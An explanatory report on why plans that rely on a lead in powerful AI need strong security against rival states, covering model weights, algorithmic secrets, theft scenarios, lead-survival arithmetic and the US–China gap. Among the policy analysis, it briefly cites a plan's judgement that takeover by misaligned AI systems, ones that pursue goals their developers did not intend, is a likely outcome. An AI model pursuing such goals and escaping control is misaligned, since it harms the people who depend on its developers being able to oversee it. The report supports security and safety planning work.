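# Protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from rival states: the security a superintelligence plan needs

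## Model weights, algorithmic secrets and the idea of a lead

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Both interest governments and companies because many proposals for building very powerful AI safely rely on one careful company or country having a lead over its rivals and using that time for safety work. A rival state that copies the weights or learns the methods can shorten or eliminate that lead.

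### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is at least as capable as any other model in existence when its developer builds it. The best-known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) trace the abilities of modern AI to three main inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. The data for a language model are mostly text, which developers gather from public sources or buy from commercial aggregators. The algorithms are the methods, from the model's overall design to many small choices about how it learns.

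Training works roughly as follows. The developer settles on an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and fills it with adjustable numbers that are close to random at the start. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Software measures how far off the prediction was and nudges every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The numbers that remain at the end are the weights. (Engineers distinguish weights from "biases", another set of learned numbers, but in discussions of security the word covers both.)

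Training a leading AI model is expensive. RAND (2024), an earlier study of how to protect weights, put the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said at a public event in March 2025 that models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train when he and his colleagues first measured how performance rose with compute and data, and that the industry was now getting to $10 billion (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

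Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). So the weights hold the result of nearly all the spending, and whoever has the file needs only chips and the architecture to use it. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Better methods have much the same effect as more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Developers were also increasing the compute they used for frontier training about fivefold a year, so the combined gain was roughly fifteenfold a year. On these averages, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about three times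 the compute for the same result. But the figures come mostly from a period when researchers published their methods, and nobody outside the companies can check whether secret methods have improved at the same rate since.

### Algorithmic secrets

RAND calls these methods "algorithmic insights". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other useful features, and sort them by the stage at which they apply.

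Pretraining and training-time insights are about how the basic model is made. The "Chinchilla" result, for example, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text performed better for the same compute.

Post-training insights improve a model after its basic training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. This is a large part of how text predictors became assistants that follow instructions.

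Insights about inference (running a trained model) and deployment make a model faster, cheaper or more capable. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them, so the answer arrives sooner.

All three examples are public, as is every other technique RAND lists as an illustration, because nobody outside a company can cite a method the company has kept secret. Outsiders learn about current secrets mainly from remarks by insiders, who may have reasons to make those secrets sound valuable.

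The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and chips. It also excludes common knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out which way to adjust each weight, unless a developer has built it into a proprietary implementation. It includes practical know-how as well as big ideas. When RAND's researchers coded the discussions at their workshop with security and AI specialists, they also counted knowledge of what does not work. A developer who hears that a rival spent months on an approach and dropped it can skip the attempt.

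### A large file and a short conversation

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so an attacker has to move a very large file, and the developer can watch for the transfer. Customers and most employees need only the model's answers, so a developer can keep the weights on a limited set of servers and let everyone else use the model through an interface that returns only outputs. Keeping weights off laptops is already part of one of the more basic benchmarks in RAND's 2024 study. The main complication is that customers expect the model to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate those servers.

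Methods are spread across code on researchers' machines, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's memories. Some are also very short. Amodei has spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted from TechCrunch in Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies from Chinese spies*. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared AI developers with quantitative trading firms, where people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their employer's advantage. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture used in today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

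Some methods are hard to reproduce from the idea alone, such as a complete custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest judging how easy a method is to defend by its size, how many people need it for their jobs, where it is kept and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Anyone who used an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering, could see the general idea, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. The researchers did not find a strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot assume that its most important methods will be easy to defend.

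People disagree about how many need to know a secret. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, while probably only dozens at any one company needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. These are one former insider's impressions, but if the second figure is even roughly right, a company could greatly reduce its exposure without crippling its research.

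Someone who obtains a model's weights can recover some of the methods that produced them, so the RAND researchers treat protecting methods as an addition to protecting weights.

### Superintelligence and automated AI research

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, including science, engineering and strategy. No such system exists. People who write about leads and theft worry most that it will be reached through automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. Better models would speed up the research that produces still better models. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback loop would be, since experiments would still take compute and time.

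AI research can be automated to different degrees, so planners pick thresholds. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which sets out what a fictional careful company called Magma should do, says the company's strategy has to change once AI software research speeds up more than threefold. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of another plan for a leading company, likewise starts its more dangerous phase at a roughly threefold speed-up. It sets a further threshold at AI systems that can automate both AI research and technical safety work.

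### What makes a lead a controlled lead

A lead here means the time the nearest rival would need to get to where the leader is now. A controlled lead is one that its holder can choose to spend on safety work. If a company that is eight months ahead stops making its models more capable for five months, and uses its staff and computers to find out whether its existing models are trustworthy, it will be three months ahead when it starts again. The *Distillation* describes such a pause, in which the company's lead time is "burned for safety". The company should use most of the lead but keep some, because it will then hand the work over to AI systems that need some lead of their own to proceed carefully.

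How much time there might be to spend depends on who is willing to act. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five plans, labelled A to E, each of which needs less political will than the one before. The first four are these:

| Situation | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | States, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
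| Plan B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| Plan C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| Plan D | A small team inside a company | Almost none |

The ten years in Plan A come from an agreement between states rather than a lead. Plans B and C depend on somebody being ahead.

A market lead is different from a technical lead. A company can have the most customers and the highest revenue while a competitor is a few weeks from matching its best model, and another company can be well ahead with a model it has not released. Revenue pays for chips, but it does not give a company time to stop development before competitors catch up.

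A company with a real lead is not always free to use it. Plan C in the *Distillation* assumes a responsible company whose leaders would slow down for several months, and even those leaders lean towards pressing on. The *Distillation* also considers having the company stop and let itself be overtaken, but rates this as quite unlikely to be politically feasible because chief executives will push to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner described the same pressure in security, where precautions that slow one company by 10 per cent may hurt it against competitors that skip them, even if the country would be better off with every company taking them. In Plan D, the leading company may be months ahead, but the few people inside it who would use the time have no say.

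A company's usable lead also depends on who its nearest rival is. An American company that is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but one month ahead of another American company has a usable lead of one month, unless the government or an agreement holds the domestic competitor back.

There is no agreed figure for how long a lead has to be. Aschenbrenner thought that one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety and that one to two months would leave none. Plan C in the *Distillation* deals with leads of one to twelve months, and its summary says that the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. These are all judgements rather than measurements. A month of pause yields more safety research when AI systems can do more of the work, so the default in the *Distillation* is to pause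 late. Redwood Research similarly advises Magma to scale up aggressively before the threefold speed-up and to spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including for extreme security.

### Theft and the other ways a lead shrinks

Theft here means that someone obtains weights or methods the developer meant to keep confidential. The thief may be a hacker or an employee, and the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The 2024 RAND study also covers mimicry of a model's weights. In distillation, a related kind of copying, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights.

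Sabotage damages the model, its data or the machines it runs on. Unlike theft, which helps the follower catch up, it shortens a lead by slowing the leader, and it calls for different defences. Sabotage can also help the leader, and the *Distillation* lists sabotage of competitors among the ways a leading project might end the race.

A rival's researchers may also find the same method for themselves, and security cannot prevent this independent rediscovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a method stays valuable its shelf life, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else thinks of it. They expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Even perfect secrecy therefore preserves the advantage from a particular method at most until a rival rediscovers it.

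A developer can choose to give up its lead by lawfully publishing its work. Aschenbrenner recalled that nearly everything was public until a couple of years before he wrote, including the basic recipe of training ever larger transformers on internet text. The leading companies have since stopped publishing their advances. Some developers also release their models' weights, and RAND pointed out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. An unauthorised leak onto the internet has the same effect. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

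It can be hard to tell these apart from outside. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek nearly matched leading American models on several benchmarks with far less reported compute, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attributed its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. The reported saving was uncertain, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

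The difference matters to a leader deciding whether to slow down. A rival that makes its own discoveries keeps advancing while the leader pauses, but one that relies mostly on leaked models and methods runs short of new material. The *Distillation* considers the second case, assuming also that American companies are coordinating with one another, and concludes that slowing down early would be "basically free". The companies might then do best to go only as fast as China would have gone by default. They would still have very little lead, since whatever they built in the meantime would leak too.

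## Why a plan that depends on a lead needs security against states

A developer that stops to do safety work is betting that no rival will catch up in the meantime. The argument for protecting it against foreign intelligence services has four premises and a conclusion.

| Step | What would have to be true | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plan spends a lead on safety. | Somebody has a lead, is free to use it, and can turn extra months into safer AI. | The protection that published plans assume |
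| 2. A theft would remove most of that lead. | The thief has the chips and skill to run and improve what it took, and could not have caught up as fast by itself. | What a rival state would gain from a theft |
| 3. Top state attackers will try, and ordinary company security will not stop them. | A rival government wants the model badly enough to spend heavily, and its spies can beat commercial defences. | The sections on model weights, algorithmic secrets, past strategic secrets and developers' current protection |
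| 4. Strong security takes years to build. | Some measures cannot be hurried, even with unlimited money. | How long it would take to close the gap |
| 5. So the work must start well before dangerous capability arrives. | Strong security would work, its cost in speed is bearable, and deterrence or an agreement between states could not do the same job. | Costs of secrecy and plans that need less of it |

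The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Even if ordinary security fails against a top state attacker, stronger security might fail too, and a developer that cannot prevent the theft however much it spends gains little by starting early. The conclusion also depends on timing. If strong security takes three years to build and the dangerous model is five years away, the developer can wait two years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Someone who expects them in 2045 can accept all four premises and see no hurry.

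### What a lead buys

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), includes a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the most capable AI a developer could build and use safely, which rises with safety research, with the most capable AI the developer has built so far. Trouble starts when the second exceeds the first. Testing can show that this is about to happen, but that helps only if the developer can then stop, and a lead lets it stop without immediately falling behind its rivals.

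Faster development also reduces how much AI systems can help with safety research, because each generation is available for less time before its successor replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation.

People may also take more risks when they are losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is lagging behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for this. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

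The experiment was very different from a national AI programme, and its result slightly complicates the argument about theft. A state that catches up by stealing has one less reason to be reckless, because it is no longer behind. But the participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. If the state that stole keeps skipping precautions, the former leader may start skipping them too.

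### Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner set out the argument at length in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, taken just before its developer put it to work at scale. He thought a theft of GPT-4's weights would matter much less. A state that had been far behind could run many copies of the stolen model, automate its own AI research and immediately start improving its systems. The leader would then have to hurry through the most dangerous period too. It would no longer have time for, say, an extra six months of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

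He wanted developers to protect their methods years before their weights needed the same protection, because they were already working out the methods that later systems would use. Extrapolating from past trends, he estimated that stealing these methods would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China. In June 2024, he also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, since a rival using a stolen method looks much like one that found it independently.

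Aschenbrenner's evidence that companies cannot protect the weights alone is an estimate he reports from an unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if stealing them were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's guess about a situation that has never arisen, but it explains why Aschenbrenner concluded that the government had to be involved.

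His case for accepting a 10 per cent slowdown in return for security depends on the slowdown being about that small and the security stopping the leak. He gave the 10 per cent figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

His argument is stronger on what happens to a developer that starts work on security late. Such a developer is close to a dangerous model and still years away from adequate security. It can build the model and let a rival steal it, or wait for the security to be ready and risk losing the lead. Safety researchers could use the time gained by waiting, but existing models and methods would still be exposed, and the rival would keep advancing.

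Aschenbrenner proposed tightening security in stages. He believed that China's leaders had not yet grasped how important AI would be, so American security only had to stay ahead of the spying China was actually doing. Companies could begin with the standards of secretive trading firms and tighten them, with government help, as the spying grew. This schedule is less daunting, but it depends on somebody noticing in time that the spying has grown.

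### Gladstone AI's last-minute theft

Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that until the United States secures its AI companies, "there is no lead for us to lose". Their report for the firm Gladstone AI draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, some of whom inspected a data centre with them.

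In one scenario, China sees that an American company is close to superintelligence and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the company in a way it can deny and gives the stolen technology to its own leading firms to finish. China ends up ahead, whereas in Aschenbrenner's version the thief only draws level.

Harris and Harris also argue that the theft of model weights could put the original developer behind in basic training. The thief would have the leader's discoveries as well as its own, and would still have the money it saved by not developing the model. They allow that the developer might still get better results from the same model if it has more chips to run it on.

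One explanation for why nobody starts on strong security in time is that governments have not yet grasped the military importance of superintelligence. This makes the security hard to justify while it can still be designed into the buildings and chips, and by the time the importance is obvious, the buildings are already up.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and many of the details are redacted. The strongest claim is that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that Beijing already knows all of the companies' methods. That is hard to reconcile with the expert estimates cited in a Cipher Brief opinion piece, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which put China seven to ten months behind. If China had all the methods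 and was still behind, the gap must come from a shortage of chips, a shortage of skill or the time it takes to apply a stolen method, and stealing methods reduces a lead by less than the argument assumes. If China did not have them all, American security was better than Harris and Harris believed.

The evidence on weight theft is just as unclear. Company insiders told the two researchers that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Both could be true, since states that steal weights have good reason to hide it.

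### Arnold's case against relying on companies

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an essay for the national security outlet War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve in months.

Arnold, a political scientist, was answering people who think that companies have enough reason to protect themselves, as well as Amodei, who had proposed a federal rule requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy, and he thought disclosure worthwhile. But disclosure does not keep spies out, and he saw asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state as "a recipe for failure".

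He suggested three levels of regulation. The government would barely regulate low-risk models. Developers of intermediate models would have to run safety tests and keep weights and sensitive methods secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

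It is hard to decide which models are high-risk. Arnold's criteria include autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which a developer can test properly only once the model exists. By then the company has already trained it in whatever building it had. He wants the White House to convene a task force of company executives, independent computer scientists and national security professionals to sort models into levels. To do this in time, the task force would need a good forecast of a model's abilities before training begins, and he doesn't explain how it would get one.

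His facts about the companies' weaknesses come largely from Gladstone AI, so the essay adds an argument but very little new evidence. Its "swiss cheese" description of American labs also appears in a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen that Aschenbrenner had quoted a year earlier. Because the three texts share some of their material, they are not three independent warnings.

### Other support, and a different conclusion

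The standard by Thiergart and colleagues offers some further support. It treats top state attackers as the main threat and concentrates on measures that developers cannot add at short notice. Its contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They did not necessarily endorse all of it, but the company staff know their employers' defences from the inside.

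In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) reports that anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do. Theft of weights or methods was also one of the most common events across the role-playing games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). This is evidence of what the players found plausible, but not of how often such attempts would succeed.

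*Against racing to AGI* argues that the likelihood of theft is a reason not to race. A country needs to get far ahead of its rivals to gain a decisive advantage, and it is unlikely to do so if they can steal its weights whenever they fall behind. In the paper's illustrative payoff table, a country that races while the other side holds back gets 4, but this falls to 3 after allowing for theft, sabotage and other obstacles. Each side also gets 3 if neither races, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

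The paper adds that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the stolen model. With that condition, the premises about theft support either securing the lead or no longer relying on one. Which is better depends mostly on whether security against a top state attacker is achievable with acceptable sacrifices. If it is not, a plan that depends on a two-year lead is unlikely to work, however early the security work starts.

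### How long a lead survives

How much security a plan needs depends heavily on the length of the safety period. Suppose a rival has the same chance p of a successful theft every year. The chance of getting through a year without a theft is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T months is (1 − p)^(T/12). The two values of p below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Safety period | Chance the lead survives if p is 10% | Chance the lead survives if p is 50% |
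|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 71% |
| 24 months | 81% | 25% |

With poor security, a company will probably keep its lead through a six-month pause, but a government with the same security will probably lose its lead during a two-year safety period. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the lead, a planner can accept a yearly risk of about 19 per cent for a six-month period, but only about 5 per cent for a 24-month one. Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government gains one to three years, therefore needs much better protection than his Plan C, in which a company has two to nine months.

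Nobody has measured p. The closest figure is the estimate from Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert, which was an overall chance of theft with no time period. But the formula can be used to examine a definition of good security. Dean counts weights as secure against a class of attacker if the defence has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal them in under two months. Suppose an attacker makes one such attempt after another, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that the weights have not been stolen is then 74 per cent after one year and 54 per cent after two, so a defence that only just met the definition would lose a two-year lead almost half the time.

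Real attempts are not independent. If the first fails because there is no way in, the next will probably fail too, so the true figure would be better than 54 per cent. An attacker might also learn from each failure, which would make the figure worse.

A constant p is unrealistic as well. A rival will try harder as the model becomes more valuable, while the developer's defences should improve, and it isn't clear which will happen faster. The formula also covers only one attacker. If two states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success a year, the lead's chance of surviving 24 months drops from 81 to 66 per cent. Finally, the formula treats any theft as the loss of the entire lead, although a thief who gets last year's weights gains much less than one who gets the newest.

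### Secure at launch, or secure from the start of training

The calculation so far counts from the start of the safety period, but the weights exist before then. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, observed that many companies' safety policies focused on having tests and adequate security in place by the time a model went on sale. That timing makes sense for products that can only hurt their customers. A car maker can leave crash tests until just before the launch, because a prototype in a locked garage is no danger to the public.

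A trained model is dangerous even if no one is using it, because someone may steal it. METR notes that a company can take a model offline if the public misuses it, and can stop its own staff from misusing it. But if the company regrets having trained the model, no longer using it does not help, because the weights can still be stolen. METR therefore advises companies to secure their weights before they develop anything more powerful.

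Once a thief has copied the weights, better security at the original company doesn't affect that copy. The thief can keep it until they have more chips, train it further, or remove its safety measures. The weights may also be worth stealing well before training is finished, because developers save intermediate versions.

A model may also be most useful between training and launch. One of the main cases Thiergart and colleagues consider is a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, they expect more and more of a model's value to come from its work inside the company. The model might spend months improving its successor before launch, and a company that planned to be secure only at launch would be unprotected for those months. Aschenbrenner also worried about where this work would happen. He expected companies to have many more chips for running models than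 for training them, and to be under great pressure to run automated researchers on all their chips, including the less protected ones.

A plan that depends on a lead therefore needs its security in place before the critical training run starts, meaning the run that produces the first model whose theft would end the lead. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, would require developers to get approval before training starts, partly to protect against theft.

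A developer may not know which training run is critical until it's over. Further training may also make an older model dangerous, and a thief who took the older weights would already have the starting point. It therefore makes sense to leave a margin by securing not only the run that seems likely to matter but the preceding run as well. Methods need protection even earlier, since researchers usually discover them before the run that uses them.

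Thiergart and colleagues aim to let a company switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. Even if they succeed, the company has to decide at least six months before the critical run, and the buildings and hardware have to be ready by then.

The same formula gives the effect of missing the deadline. If training and internal use take six months before a 24-month safety period begins, the exposure lasts 30 months. The chance of keeping the lead then falls from 81 to 77 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and from 25 to 18 per cent if p is 50 per cent. Even if security is perfect from launch day onwards, a yearly risk of 50 per cent during the six months before launch leaves a 29 per cent chance that a rival has a copy by then.

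## What a rival state would gain from a theft

The survival odds in the previous section are calculated as if any theft would erase the whole lead. A real theft could erase less of it, depending on how far behind the thief was, how many chips it has, and whether it took a finished model or the methods for making one. Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States and China.

### How far behind Chinese models are

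Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 are mostly close to that average. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that writes about AI risk, estimated six and a half months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article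 added that the gap could grow to nine months, because the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

Performance scores make the gap look very small, but they don't show how many months of work the last few points take. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites a Stanford report that put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent by March 2026.

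The estimates in months measure the time since the release of the American model that matched today's best Chinese model. A developer considering a pause needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, but *How far behind are open models?* points out that nobody can measure that yet.

They also leave out models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's guess. If the guess is right, a thief who got inside an American company could gain about nine months.

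The gap may soon become harder to measure. Outsiders have been able to test Chinese models easily because most Chinese developers published their weights. In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce had also proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could restrict the use abroad of language models considered "world-leading". If the best Chinese models stay inside China, foreign testers will tend to underestimate them. A theft would also be harder to notice, since one sign of it would be a Chinese model that is suddenly much better than expected.

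### The shortage of chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese companies rent abroad. From past trends in how ability rises with compute, it concluded that this advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The growth rates given earlier imply a similar lead. If the leader's effective compute (chips and better methods combined) grows fifteenfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth as much is about a year behind.

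Other estimates of the ratio are smaller. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent, or roughly five to one. That analysis is older and covers whole countries, whereas the 16-to-1 figure covers the leading AI companies. A government that had stolen a model could pool chips from all its companies to compete with a single American developer, so the relevant ratio would probably be below 16 to 1.

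China makes few advanced chips itself. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. How much China could do with a stolen model therefore depends partly on American export rules.

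### What stolen weights give

A state that steals the weights can run the model without the developer watching. The state can retrain the model, remove its safety measures, put it to work on AI research, and use it to train the state's own models. Ordinary customers can do a little of this through the developer's interface, but the developer limits what they can ask and hides much of the model's reasoning.

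The value of a stolen model falls as the leader moves on. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so a rival seven months behind would gain about eight points by stealing the newest model. If it only ran the model, it would be seven months behind again seven months later, and by then its own developers would probably have matched what it stole. A single theft therefore gains a country with strong developers only as much time as it was behind, unless it can build on what it took, but a country without such developers could gain years.

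A stolen model does not go out of date while the leader has paused development. A thief that takes the newest weights at the start of a two-year safety pause stays level with the leader until the pause ends, and can overtake the leader by continuing to develop the model. Theft is therefore a much greater threat to a plan that depends on a pause than to a company that keeps developing new models.

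A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, one of the strongest models of its kind, in 2025, so many people used it that the company had to acknowledge how slow it was. DeepSeek delayed a launch to avoid similar trouble. Both companies had good weights but too few chips to serve their customers. A government could partly get around such a shortage by denying the public access and reserving the chips for its own work.

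Research needs more compute than that. If the leader can run 160,000 copies of a model as automated researchers, a thief with a sixteenth of the chips can run 10,000. Its research would be less than 16 times slower, because 160,000 researchers get in one another's way more than 10,000 do. But the thief would also be short of chips for testing the researchers' ideas, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

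Engineering skill would probably limit China less than computing hardware would. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan pointed to innovations in Chinese companies' published research that American AI researchers had recognised. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reviews the advantages people often credit China with, including its engineers, data and electricity supply, and concludes that the binding limit is the number of advanced chips and the amount of memory. A stolen model built for Nvidia's chips would need adapting before it ran well on Huawei's, but DeepSeek is already doing that kind of work for its own models.

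### What stolen methods give

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but the thief has to train those models itself. RAND reported that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year on average, which gives a way to estimate the gain.

If a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute steals a year's worth of methods that it did not have, it needs a third as much compute as before for the same result. Its 16-fold shortage then has the effect of a 5.3-fold one (16 ÷ 3). Ability tends to rise with each doubling of compute, so the gap is best measured with logarithms. By that measure, the theft closes about 40 per cent of the gap (log 3 ÷ log 16 ≈ 0.40). Closing all of it would take about two and a half years' worth of methods (log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5).

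That sum overstates the gain from the theft, because the leader has the same methods and uses them on 16 times as many chips. A rival whose methods were a year out of date was at a 48-fold disadvantage (16 × 3), and the theft reduces that to 16-fold. As Ho writes in the Epoch essay, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick. Stolen methods cannot bring a rival with far fewer chips level with the leader while the leader keeps going.

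If the leader pauses, the rival has a fixed target, and stolen methods that reduce the compute it needs let it reach that target sooner. If the rival's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, like that of the leading companies, a threefold saving in compute brings the target about five months closer (12 × log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 4.9) and shrinks a seven-month lead to about two. If a shortage of new chips limits that growth to fivefold a year, the same saving brings the target about eight months closer. A rival that is short of chips therefore gains more time from stolen methods.

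Ho points out that even a company that learned all of a competitor's methods on the day of a model's release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Some methods also give larger gains to developers with more compute, which favours the leader.

RAND's warning that theft could "compress years of AI progress" applies less to China than to a state whose methods are years behind. China's models are seven months behind overall, so its methods are probably not several years behind.

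The thief might also have soon found the methods independently. Ho mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new generation of closed models.

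People also disagree about the threefold figure. *Catch up algorithmic progress* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a rival would make up a 16-fold shortage of compute in about eight months without stealing anything, and a paused leader would lose its lead almost as quickly with perfect security as without it. A critic replied that the result comes mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Those models are unusually easy to match with less compute, so sixtyfold is probably far too high for the models a thief would want.

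### The numbers in "Security Forecast"

Dean tried to quantify the effect of a theft for the scenario *AI 2027*. In his forecast, a fictional Chinese project, DeepCent, stays about six months behind the American company OpenBrain until early 2027, when China steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model. The gap measured in late 2026 was close to the six months he assumed.

His main measure is how many times faster AI research goes with the help of AI systems:

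| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's speed-up | DeepCent's speed-up | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027, after the theft | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

After the theft DeepCent's speed-up rises only from 75 to 80 per cent of OpenBrain's, and by December 2027 DeepCent is much further behind in speed than it was before the theft. This is partly because of American cyberattacks, and Dean puts the resulting slowdown at 40 per cent by then. Without the attacks DeepCent's speed-up would be about 330, still only a third of OpenBrain's.

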